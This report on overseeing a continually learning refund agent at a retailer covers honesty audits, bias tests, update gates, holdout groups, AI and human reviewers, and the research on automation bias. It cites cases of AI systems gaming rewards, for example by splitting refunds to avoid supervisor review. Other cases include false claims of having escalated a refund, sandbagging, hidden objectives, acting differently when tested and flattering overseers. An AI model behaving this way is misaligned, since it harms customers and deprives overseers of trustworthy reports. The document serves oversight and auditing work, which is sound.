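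The same experts thought that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. The exceptions are mostly in pricing, aggressive efforts to raise revenue, and changes to the quality of content. For example, Facebook removed some quality controls from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. An agent that learns to please customers quickly seems closer to these exceptions than to a typical Netflix test. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive.

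A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, even if nobody games it. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes this "surrogate paradox" for streaming services, and it could also affect the retailer. Suppose a chattier agent raises the average rating by 0.2 stars among the 80% of customers who would stay regardless, and lowers it by 0.1 among the 20% who are undecided. The overall average rises by 0.14 stars, but if retention among the undecided falls from 50% to 45%, the retailer loses one more customer in every hundred.

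Gaming makes short-term measures even less reliable. One workshop participant pointed out that if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity then no longer predicts day-60 activity. An agent that learned from 14-day repeat orders might similarly raise them by issuing vouchers that expire on day 13.

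Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot validate a surrogate without some long experiments. Netflix has many, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 of the company's past tests to compare how much several launch rules would have improved its main long-term measure. The retailer has none, so it will have to start by running one.

### Honesty

"Be honest" is too vague for two reviewers to apply in the same way, but they can check the record to see whether an agent followed specific rules, such as those in a refund policy. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, includes an airline's policy that forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer asks. If a flight is cancelled and an eligible customer complains, the agent may give a certificate worth $100 per passenger after confirming the facts.

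In a sampled honesty review, staff could draw conversations at random, list what the agent claimed or promised in each, and compare the list with the order history, the refund policy and the log of the agent's actions. Any false statement about a product, the policy, the customer's rights or what the agent has done would count as a violation.

The action log is essential because a false claim to have done something reads exactly like a true one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support desk where a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. One wrong reply falsely claims that the agent has passed the request to Finance. In another task, the firm's own instructions tell the agent to say that a request is with Finance when nobody has sent it there, and obeying counts as the wrong answer. The retailer's committee should likewise judge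 honesty by whether the agent tells the customer the truth, because otherwise a lie would pass the test whenever the firm had instructed the agent to tell it.

An agent can also mislead a customer by leaving something out, such as the customer's legal right to a refund. Reviewers can ask whether the customer probably left with a false belief about something important. They will disagree about this more often than about false statements, so two people should judge some of the conversations separately, and the committee should see how often they differed.

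### Equal treatment

To test for equal treatment, the retailer can compare refund decisions on similar complaints across groups it chooses beforehand, such as customers who write in different languages or who are new to the shop. It should compare the share of complaints refunded, the amount refunded, and the number of messages it took to get a refund. The number of messages would show whether the agent refunds only customers who keep asking.

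If 10% of the retailer's conversations are in Spanish, that is 60,000 a month, enough that chance typically moves the gap in refund rates between Spanish and other conversations by only about 0.2 percentage points. A one-point gap would be easy to detect but harder to explain, because Spanish-speaking customers might have bought more fragile goods.

In a paired test, staff send the same complaint twice to a copy of the agent, changing only the name or the dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested a retail chatbot on shopping questions and found statistically significant differences between dialects.

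Paired tests can mislead too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The models always ranked four applications equally when only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not evidence about race. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models said it was a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time.

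Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the retailer should mix its paired complaints in with ordinary ones and vary the irrelevant details. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) also argues that less obvious prompts can reveal bias that near-identical pairs hide. The null result does not show that models in general are unbiased. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) found 506 cases of implicit bias across 17 areas of everyday life, but it searched specifically for such cases, so the total does not show how common they are.

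Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats, checking that the groups saw comparable cases, and including a planted control. In their own data, one apparent gap of 0.32 shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for the groups having received different applications. For a planted control, the retailer could build a copy of the agent that secretly pays one group 5% less. If the test misses that difference, finding no difference in the real agent is very weak evidence that none exists.

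### When aims conflict

These measures will sometimes conflict, so it is better to decide beforehand how much of one aim the agent may give up for another. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, treat a new version as acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and not worse on any other by more than a preset margin. The figures in the table illustrate what the retailer's committee might choose.

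| Aim | Quick measure | Slower or independent check | Limit relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep customers | Star ratings | Six-month retention | Learning stops if retention is one point lower |
| Protect the margin | Refund cost per complaint | What the baseline would have paid on the same complaints | 5% higher |
| Follow the refund policy | Automatic rule checks | Human verdicts on sampled refunds | One point more wrong refunds |
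| Be honest | Test cases that tempt the agent to lie | Sampled honesty review | No increase that the committee would tolerate for a gain elsewhere |
| Treat customers equally | Gaps in refund rates | Disguised paired complaints | A one-point wider gap needs an explanation |

Suppose the agent's ratings fall by 0.05 stars when it tells customers plainly that the policy excludes their claim, and recover when it vaguely promises to look into it. The committee should decide how the agent answers, rather than the team that runs it, because the firm judges that team by the agent's ratings. The committee can't set aside a legal duty for the sake of another aim, and it should ask the board to decide on changes of business strategy, such as accepting lower profits to keep more customers.

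A one-page record of the decision can cover the aims in conflict, the evidence, the options, the choice and its reasons, any dissent, and a date for review. It should also name the update gate setting that engineers changed as a result, because a decision has no effect on the agent until it is implemented.

### Tests that the learning process never sees

A candidate update will tend to pass the update gate's test cases if engineers or software have tuned it on those cases. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* reports fixes that passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on inputs the evaluation didn't cover. This is one reason Microsoft has a person approve each candidate.

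The committee needs a private set of test cases, written by people outside the team that runs the agent. The set should cover past failures, attempted fraud, and rare requests that the monthly figures miss, such as a caller asking for someone else's address. The team should receive only the scores, because a list of failed cases would soon become training material.

Even the scores leak some information about the test cases. After the gate has accepted or rejected 144 versions based on these scores, the surviving versions will suit those particular cases, partly by luck. The retailer can replace some cases each month and keep others sealed for the committee's quarterly review.

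The number of cases also limits what a test can detect. If the agent passes 95% of 500 cases, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point. Such a test could not detect a fall of 0.1 points, so a gate that tolerates small drops would let it through.

### Comparison with a fixed baseline

A test that compares each update only with the previous version can miss a large, gradual decline. If each update may score up to 0.1 percentage points below its predecessor, an agent that starts the month at 95% and is updated 144 times could end it at 80.6% without failing a comparison. Also comparing each update with a fixed baseline would reveal the decline.

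Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep", which happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng and colleagues simulated it for diagnostic software, where "nearly as good" meant within five points. In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In a second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and recovering. The table shows sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the final version identified, averaged over 50 runs.

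| Each candidate has to match | Steady decline (started at 78.8%) | Improvement, then swings (started at 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The second simulation shows that comparing candidates only with the original version can miss a decline. Once the software had improved, it could lose most of the gain and still beat the original. The retailer should therefore compare each candidate with both the original and the best version it has approved since.

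Feng and colleagues found that even the strictest policy failed when conditions changed so much that a worse version could temporarily look better. In that simulation, the software ended at 63.3% sensitivity, while the original version would have scored 77.3%. A retailer could make the same mistake by approving a version because it handles complaints about unwanted gifts well in December. It should test the new version and the baseline on the same current complaints for a full year before replacing the baseline.

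Staff can compare the current agent with the baseline version by sending the baseline a sample of real complaints, without letting it reply to customers or pay refunds. The comparison is most reliable for the first reply, because nobody knows how the customer would have answered a different one. When the refund policy changes, the baseline goes out of date. The committee should then explicitly approve a new baseline and keep the old one, so that it can still measure the total change since the beginning.

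Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without also blocking many good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. An agent that changes every five hours would go through about 3,500 updates in two years, so the retailer should probably review it much more often.

### Customers who stay on the frozen version

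Replaying complaints can show what the agent would say differently, but not whether customers stay. To find that out, the retailer can choose 1% of its customers at random and serve them with the frozen baseline while everyone else gets the learning agent. It should assign each customer to one version instead of assigning each conversation separately, since a customer served by both versions can't be counted in either group.

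Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes the same method for measuring the combined effect of many product changes, typically with 1% to 5% of users. Ten changes that each show a 1% gain in tests may not produce 10% in total, because one change can cancel another or capture the same benefit. The effects of the retailer's 144 monthly approvals may not add up either, and a short A/B test of a single update would not show whether they do. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew had done well in an A/B test.

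Keeping only 1% of customers on the frozen version makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose 3 million customers use the agent and 60% would normally still be buying after six months. With 30,000 of them on the frozen version, the retailer has about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-percentage-point difference in retention. It would probably miss a drop of 0.5 points, or almost 15,000 lost customers. With a 5% group, it could detect a difference of about 0.4 points, but 150,000 people would stay on an old version.

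Keeping a group of people on the frozen version could be unfair to them if the learning agent is better. Spotify notes that most teams set a maximum duration and refresh the group from time to time, but the retailer would need to keep the same people in its group for the full six months. It should still correct legal errors in the frozen version.

The groups also have to stay separate. If the frozen version reads memories written by the learning agent, it is no longer frozen. Customers in different groups may also tell each other which complaints earn a refund. After six months, the learning agent will have gone through about 876 updates, so the result reflects the whole learning process and cannot identify which update did the damage.

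### What a sample can prove

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no dishonesty. If 1% of all conversations were dishonest, a sample of 300 would include no dishonest ones only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If the agent has 20,000 conversations a day, about 200 of them could still be dishonest.

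Dividing 3 by the number of conversations reviewed without finding a violation gives an approximate upper bound on the violation rate. To lower that bound to 0.01%, or two conversations a day, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a violation. At three minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours, or more than nine people working full time for a month. The original 300 take 15 hours. A single violation among those 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

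The calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every violation. If they catch 80%, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out only rates above about 1.25%. The sample is also spread over the whole month, so it includes roughly two conversations from each version of the agent. Suppose one version lied to 10% of its customers for five hours before an update replaced it. That version would have lied to about 417 people, but the monthly sample would have only a 19% chance of including any of them.

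Reviewers can learn more in the same hours by sampling only the conversations where the harm they are looking for could occur. For example, if 2,000 conversations a day end in a refusal and reviewers find no mistaken refusals in a random sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that there are no more than about 20 a day.

The sample must be chosen at random from the group it is meant to represent. Microsoft (2026) offers a feature that selects the "most signal-rich interactions" for evaluation. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the selected conversations are weak evidence about the rest. The retailer should therefore report their results separately.

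### How well outside audits work

An alignment audit goes beyond reading an agent's past conversations and tries to discover what the model is disposed to do, including things that ordinary customers have not yet prompted. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which four teams searched for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The paper also mentions another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

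Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a blind exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated auditor from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of other models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who were wrong, and not to admit it. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

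With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many text fragments for the target to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some targets but never matched the best prompting tools overall, and one of them reduced success to 22.3%. The auditor often ignored useful tools or followed false leads from noisy ones.

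The way the researchers trained the target mattered at least as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on targets with the easiest type of training and 22.2% on those with the hardest. The researchers implanted these behaviours deliberately, which may make them easier to find than habits that build up over thousands of customer conversations. The percentages apply only to this auditor, and a more capable one might do better.

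Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers and behaved normally with everybody else, much as a commercial agent might treat a few customers differently. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they made up users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the versions.

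A clean audit should make a committee only a little less suspicious of an agent. Suppose the members think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden fault. If an auditor who would find such a fault 58% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If the auditor would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to 8%.

The retailer's contract should specify what the auditor can use, including control over the raw text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat window does not give. The committee could also give the auditor several copies of the agent, one with a planted fault, such as paying anyone who threatens a bad review. The committee would learn more from whether the auditor finds the fault than from a list of the auditor's qualifications.

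### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all 20,000 conversations each day, which would remove the problem of small samples if its judgements were reliable. Some AI judgements are reliable. When *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared an AI judge with six people on whether replies broke particular rules, the judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

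*PROBE* (2026), which tested whether agents complied with company policies, found the opposite. Its judge flagged 159 of 207 cases as violations, while the human reviewers found 42. The judge missed four real violations and raised 121 false alarms. If it had the same error rates at the retailer and 1% of conversations contained a violation, it would flag about 14,700 conversations a day.

Other AI reviewers make the opposite error and miss violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a panel of three recent models: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On 30 runs from one benchmark, human reviewers identified five violations, and the panel found one of them. The panel agreed with the humans on 24 of the 30 runs, but a reviewer who approved everything would have agreed on 25. A vendor's claim of "80% agreement" can therefore be worthless when violations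 are rare. The estimate is rough because there were only five violations, but the result shows that strong models on a panel can miss the same ones.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which rule it is checking. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studied agents with memory, the judge caught 98% of confidentiality violations, but only 39% of its confidentiality alarms were correct. For unauthorised actions, it caught 86% of violations, and 68% of its alarms were correct. The retailer should measure the judge's errors separately for false promises, wrong refunds and privacy violations.

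Workload may affect how well even an AI auditor performs. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated an AI auditor that checked medical decisions for bias. The auditor missed 18.4% of biased outcomes when it had enough capacity and 43.8% when it was overloaded. The simulation used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, so the gap is more relevant here than the exact rates.

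Even a fairly good reviewer would leave people with many flags to check. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean conversations. If 200 of the day's 20,000 conversations are dishonest, it flags 1,170, 180 of them correctly. Checking every flag would take people more than 58 hours. They could instead check a random sample of the flags, or only those that involve money or personal data, and would still find violations far faster than by reading conversations at random.

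The retailer can't know that the reviewer catches 90% unless people also read some of the conversations it passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI reviewers in a live transaction system, argues that firms should use the measured miss rate to correct the quality they report. If a reviewer is known to catch half of all false promises and people confirm 40 of its flags, the committee's report should estimate 80 false promises. Planted violations can help measure the miss rate, although real ones may be harder to spot.

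AI reviewers are good for finding cases and directing human attention, but the upper bound in the committee's report should come from the random sample that humans review. The AI reviewer should use a different model from the agent and the update gate, and its verdicts should not feed into the agent's reward signal. Otherwise the agent can learn which violations the reviewer overlooks.

The reviewer may also treat customers or staff unequally. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests for this by rewriting call transcripts, for example with a different dialect or a mention of a disability, and checking whether the verdict changes. The retailer can run the same test on its honesty reviewer, using conversations that people have already judged.

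## Studies of people who supervise automated systems

All of the retailer's sampling figures depend on reviewers recognising the bad conversations they read. Psychologists have studied such work for decades, mostly with pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners, and Anthropic has published figures on people who supervise its coding agent. Most of these studies tested people working alone, so their results apply fairly directly to the retailer's supervisors and duty officer, but only by inference to a committee.

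### How supervising an agent can wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisor starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or any code that passes its tests. Because the agent does most of the work, the supervisor also gets less practice and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine handles, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases it can't.

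This is a position paper with almost no effect sizes, so its case depends on the studies it cites. The clearest measured loss of skill comes from a study of four Polish medical centres. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors began using AI in other colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study covered 1,443 patients but was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had left navigation decisions to an expert system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once the system failed. A third study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but it had only 54 participants and tested essay writing rather than supervision.

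None of the three studies followed people who supervised AI agents for months, so the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is plausible but not yet demonstrated for the retailer's supervisors. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. Committee members have a different problem, since many have never handled a refund and so have no skill at it to lose.

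Weak supervision can also affect what the agent learns. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired supervisor's quick approvals enter the reward signal. The learning process may then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review even weaker. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but do not test it. The best experimental support comes from Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to win human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but it increased the rate at which people accepted wrong ones by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

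The retailer's agent had learned to split $300 refunds because splitting earned an average reward of 0.6, while asking the supervisor earned 0.5. If the supervisor gets tired and refuses only a quarter of requests instead of half, asking earns 0.75, so the agent learns to stop splitting. The monthly report would then show fewer refusals and less evasion, even though the retailer paid more bad claims.

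### Accepting the machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its recommendations about two-thirds of the time when the other instruments contradicted them.

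A follow-up in 2000 found that crews of two missed events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. This is some of the most relevant evidence for a committee, because it suggests that adding a second person is not enough to reduce these errors. Training about automation bias made people follow wrong advice less often but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on professionals who used a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 people add numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay, and used the results to train models that predicted performance. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking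 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told those with an AI which one it was.

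The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were not simply obeying it. Choosing between two applicants by coin toss would match the advice about half the time. An early summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored" the advice. Participants also overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The fair AI reduced bias by sex but not by nationality, and German and Italian participants each tended to favour applicants from their own country.

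At the retailer, a supervisor who shares the agent's prejudice against some customers will probably not correct it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Written rules would help supervisors decide when to override the agent. It is harder to keep them from putting the company first, because they work for the company that profits from the agent.

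Human review can also make good advice worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and raises the question of how the doctors could tell which of its diagnoses to reject. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were already better than the AI. A supervisor who can phone the courier about a broken kettle can therefore contribute more than one who only rereads the agent's summary.

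It is also hard to prove that automation bias caused a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been, and people may disagree about that in questions of fairness. A firm can largely avoid this problem by testing its reviewers on cases with clear answers.

### Missing faults because they are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the standard demonstration that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

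Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses, which people fixed when they were allowed to correct their answers. But Wolfe's group found that with harder images, people still missed rare targets even when they could make corrections. Professionals also miss rare targets. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

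Wolfe's group concluded that rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report something, and has little effect on how well they can see it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection, the task of distinguishing a meaningful signal from noise. In the standard theory, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should report a fault when the evidence for it exceeds:

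threshold = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of conversations that contain a fault, and the evidence is how many times more likely a conversation like this is when there is a fault than when there isn't. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, a false alarm costs $2 of staff time and missing a wrong refund costs $25. The threshold is 99 × 2/25, or about 8, so the reviewer should let mildly suspicious refunds pass. If the fault is disclosing a home address, and each miss costs $5,000 with the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.04, and the reviewer should report almost anything that might be a disclosure.

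It is therefore reasonable for reviewers to miss some faults, but they can't learn which ones from being asked to "be more careful". The committee has to tell them how much harm each kind of miss causes.

A recent failure can make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, even after seeing the previous round's outcome, so the retailer can't rely on reviewers' own assessment of their performance.

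### What approval figures leave out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before it ran commands or edited files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a rate of 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

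An approval rate cannot show whether people are paying attention. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who never reads the requests approves 100%. Anthropic's 97% could come from careful people facing mostly harmless commands, or from careless people who sometimes refuse for convenience. The 39% is ambiguous too, because a user may reject a safe plan that isn't what she wanted. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, so the requests that reach people are not a representative sample of all commands.

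Anthropic measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. But even if real users were three times as likely to refuse, they would miss most of these commands.

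The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused 6. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Adding their review to the check would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point. Anthropic had earlier reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

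According to The Decoder's account of another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The same study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%.

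Experienced users may be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which could be a better use of their attention. But the interruption rate does not show whether they stopped the right actions, or how many bad ones they missed. Likewise, if the retailer's committee learns that supervisors approve 97% of large refunds, it still needs to know how many of the bad refunds they refuse.

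### When human review makes a weak system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued from this kind of evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that most of them require. He thinks requiring it anyway does harm, because it makes flawed or controversial algorithms look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

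Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, cites studies on its podcast that find people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. This trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He also describes Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the technology, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. At the retailer, that operator could be a supervisor who approved one disastrous refund after 200 harmless ones.

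Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which agencies must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before the public reviews and approves the proposal. A committee that can change the reward signal or stop the agent is closer to this than a supervisor who approves individual decisions, so his critique is less damaging to committees than to individual reviewers. But a committee can also make a weak system look respectable, especially if the retailer advertises the committee to customers and the committee has never refused anything.

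The retailer could answer Green by setting a standard in advance, such as counting supervisors as a safeguard only if they catch at least 70% of planted bad refunds. If they catch 14%, the retailer would have to lower the agent's refund ceiling or find another control. Laux similarly argues that giving an overseer two sheets of instructions satisfies a training checklist, but only a test shows whether the overseer can follow them.

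### What committee members don't tell each other

Suppose four committee members must decide whether to keep the agent's current version or return to the fixed baseline. All four know that under the current version, ratings are up, replies are faster, and refund costs are within the limit. Each also knows about one problem that the others don't. The engineer has seen the agent skip an identity check, the lawyer has read a complaint about a false promise, the finance manager has noticed more returns, and the head of service knows that Spanish-speaking customers wait longer. Each member therefore knows three reasons to keep the version and only one against, although the committee as a whole knows three for and four against.

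A hidden profile is a decision problem in which group members can identify the best choice only by combining what they separately know. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in 1985 with groups of four students choosing among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the favourable facts about that candidate among the members, fewer than a quarter did.

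Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each of n members has a chance q of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that the group hears a fact known to everybody is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 30%, a five-member committee has an 83% chance of hearing a fact that every member knows, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. Increasing the committee to eight members raises the first figure to 94% and leaves the second unchanged. Members also tend to stick to their first preference and discount facts that contradict it, so mentioning a fact may not change the decision.

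Later research supports the original result. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch (2009) reviewed 72 studies of teams and found a correlation of 0.42 between sharing information and performance, which is fairly strong for research of this kind.

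These studies tested groups, so they are closer to a committee's work than the studies of screeners or programmers. But they usually brought strangers together for one short discussion, and the researchers decided what information each person had. Members of the retailer's committee know each other's jobs and can ask for papers beforehand. They also have reasons to keep quiet that the students didn't, such as a bonus that depends on the agent's sales.

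### What helps, and by how much

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. It lists four conditions for effective oversight. The people responsible need access to the relevant information, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A committee that gets excellent reports but cannot stop the agent fails the second condition. A duty officer whose bonus depends on sales may fail the fourth, even with good alarms. Most tested remedies help people notice faults, but do little for overseers who lack authority or don't want to find them.

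Planted errors are among the measures with the best evidence. In a 2007 study, Wolfe's group gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. This helped them keep a better standard for deciding whether a target was present when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to change their standard had failed. Airports already project false threats into X-ray images, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the equivalent for agents.

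The retailer could add 15 faulty conversations to the 300 its reviewers read each month. If they catch 12, their measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 96%. After three months at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 65% to 90%. Some of the planted faults should be subtle, and engineers must keep the planted conversations out of the records the agent learns from.

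Showing reviewers fewer cases probably helps too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians whose software gave them reminders about patients' care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit, and acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, and visits with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a good reason not to send reviewers every rejection from an update gate when five in six are false alarms.

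The evidence on giving people more time is weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but they may have slowed down because they had noticed the defect. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs. One made people wait, one made them decide before they saw the AI's advice, and one showed the advice only on request. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a retailer that chooses its review software by staff satisfaction could easily choose one that helps less.

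In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether or not it was right. This drawback may be acceptable in an honesty review, since an unnecessary second look takes only a few minutes and a missed lie could do much more harm.

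Committee members should also form a view before they meet, but they should not open the meeting by announcing it. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions. Disagreement is useful too. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three and found that groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved a hidden profile. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when none of the preferences was right.

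The retailer's chair could therefore collect written verdicts privately, then ask each member for one fact the others may not know, and reveal the verdicts only after the group has discussed those facts. Announcing who is responsible for which subject also helps, because groups in other experiments discussed more unshared information when they knew who the experts were.
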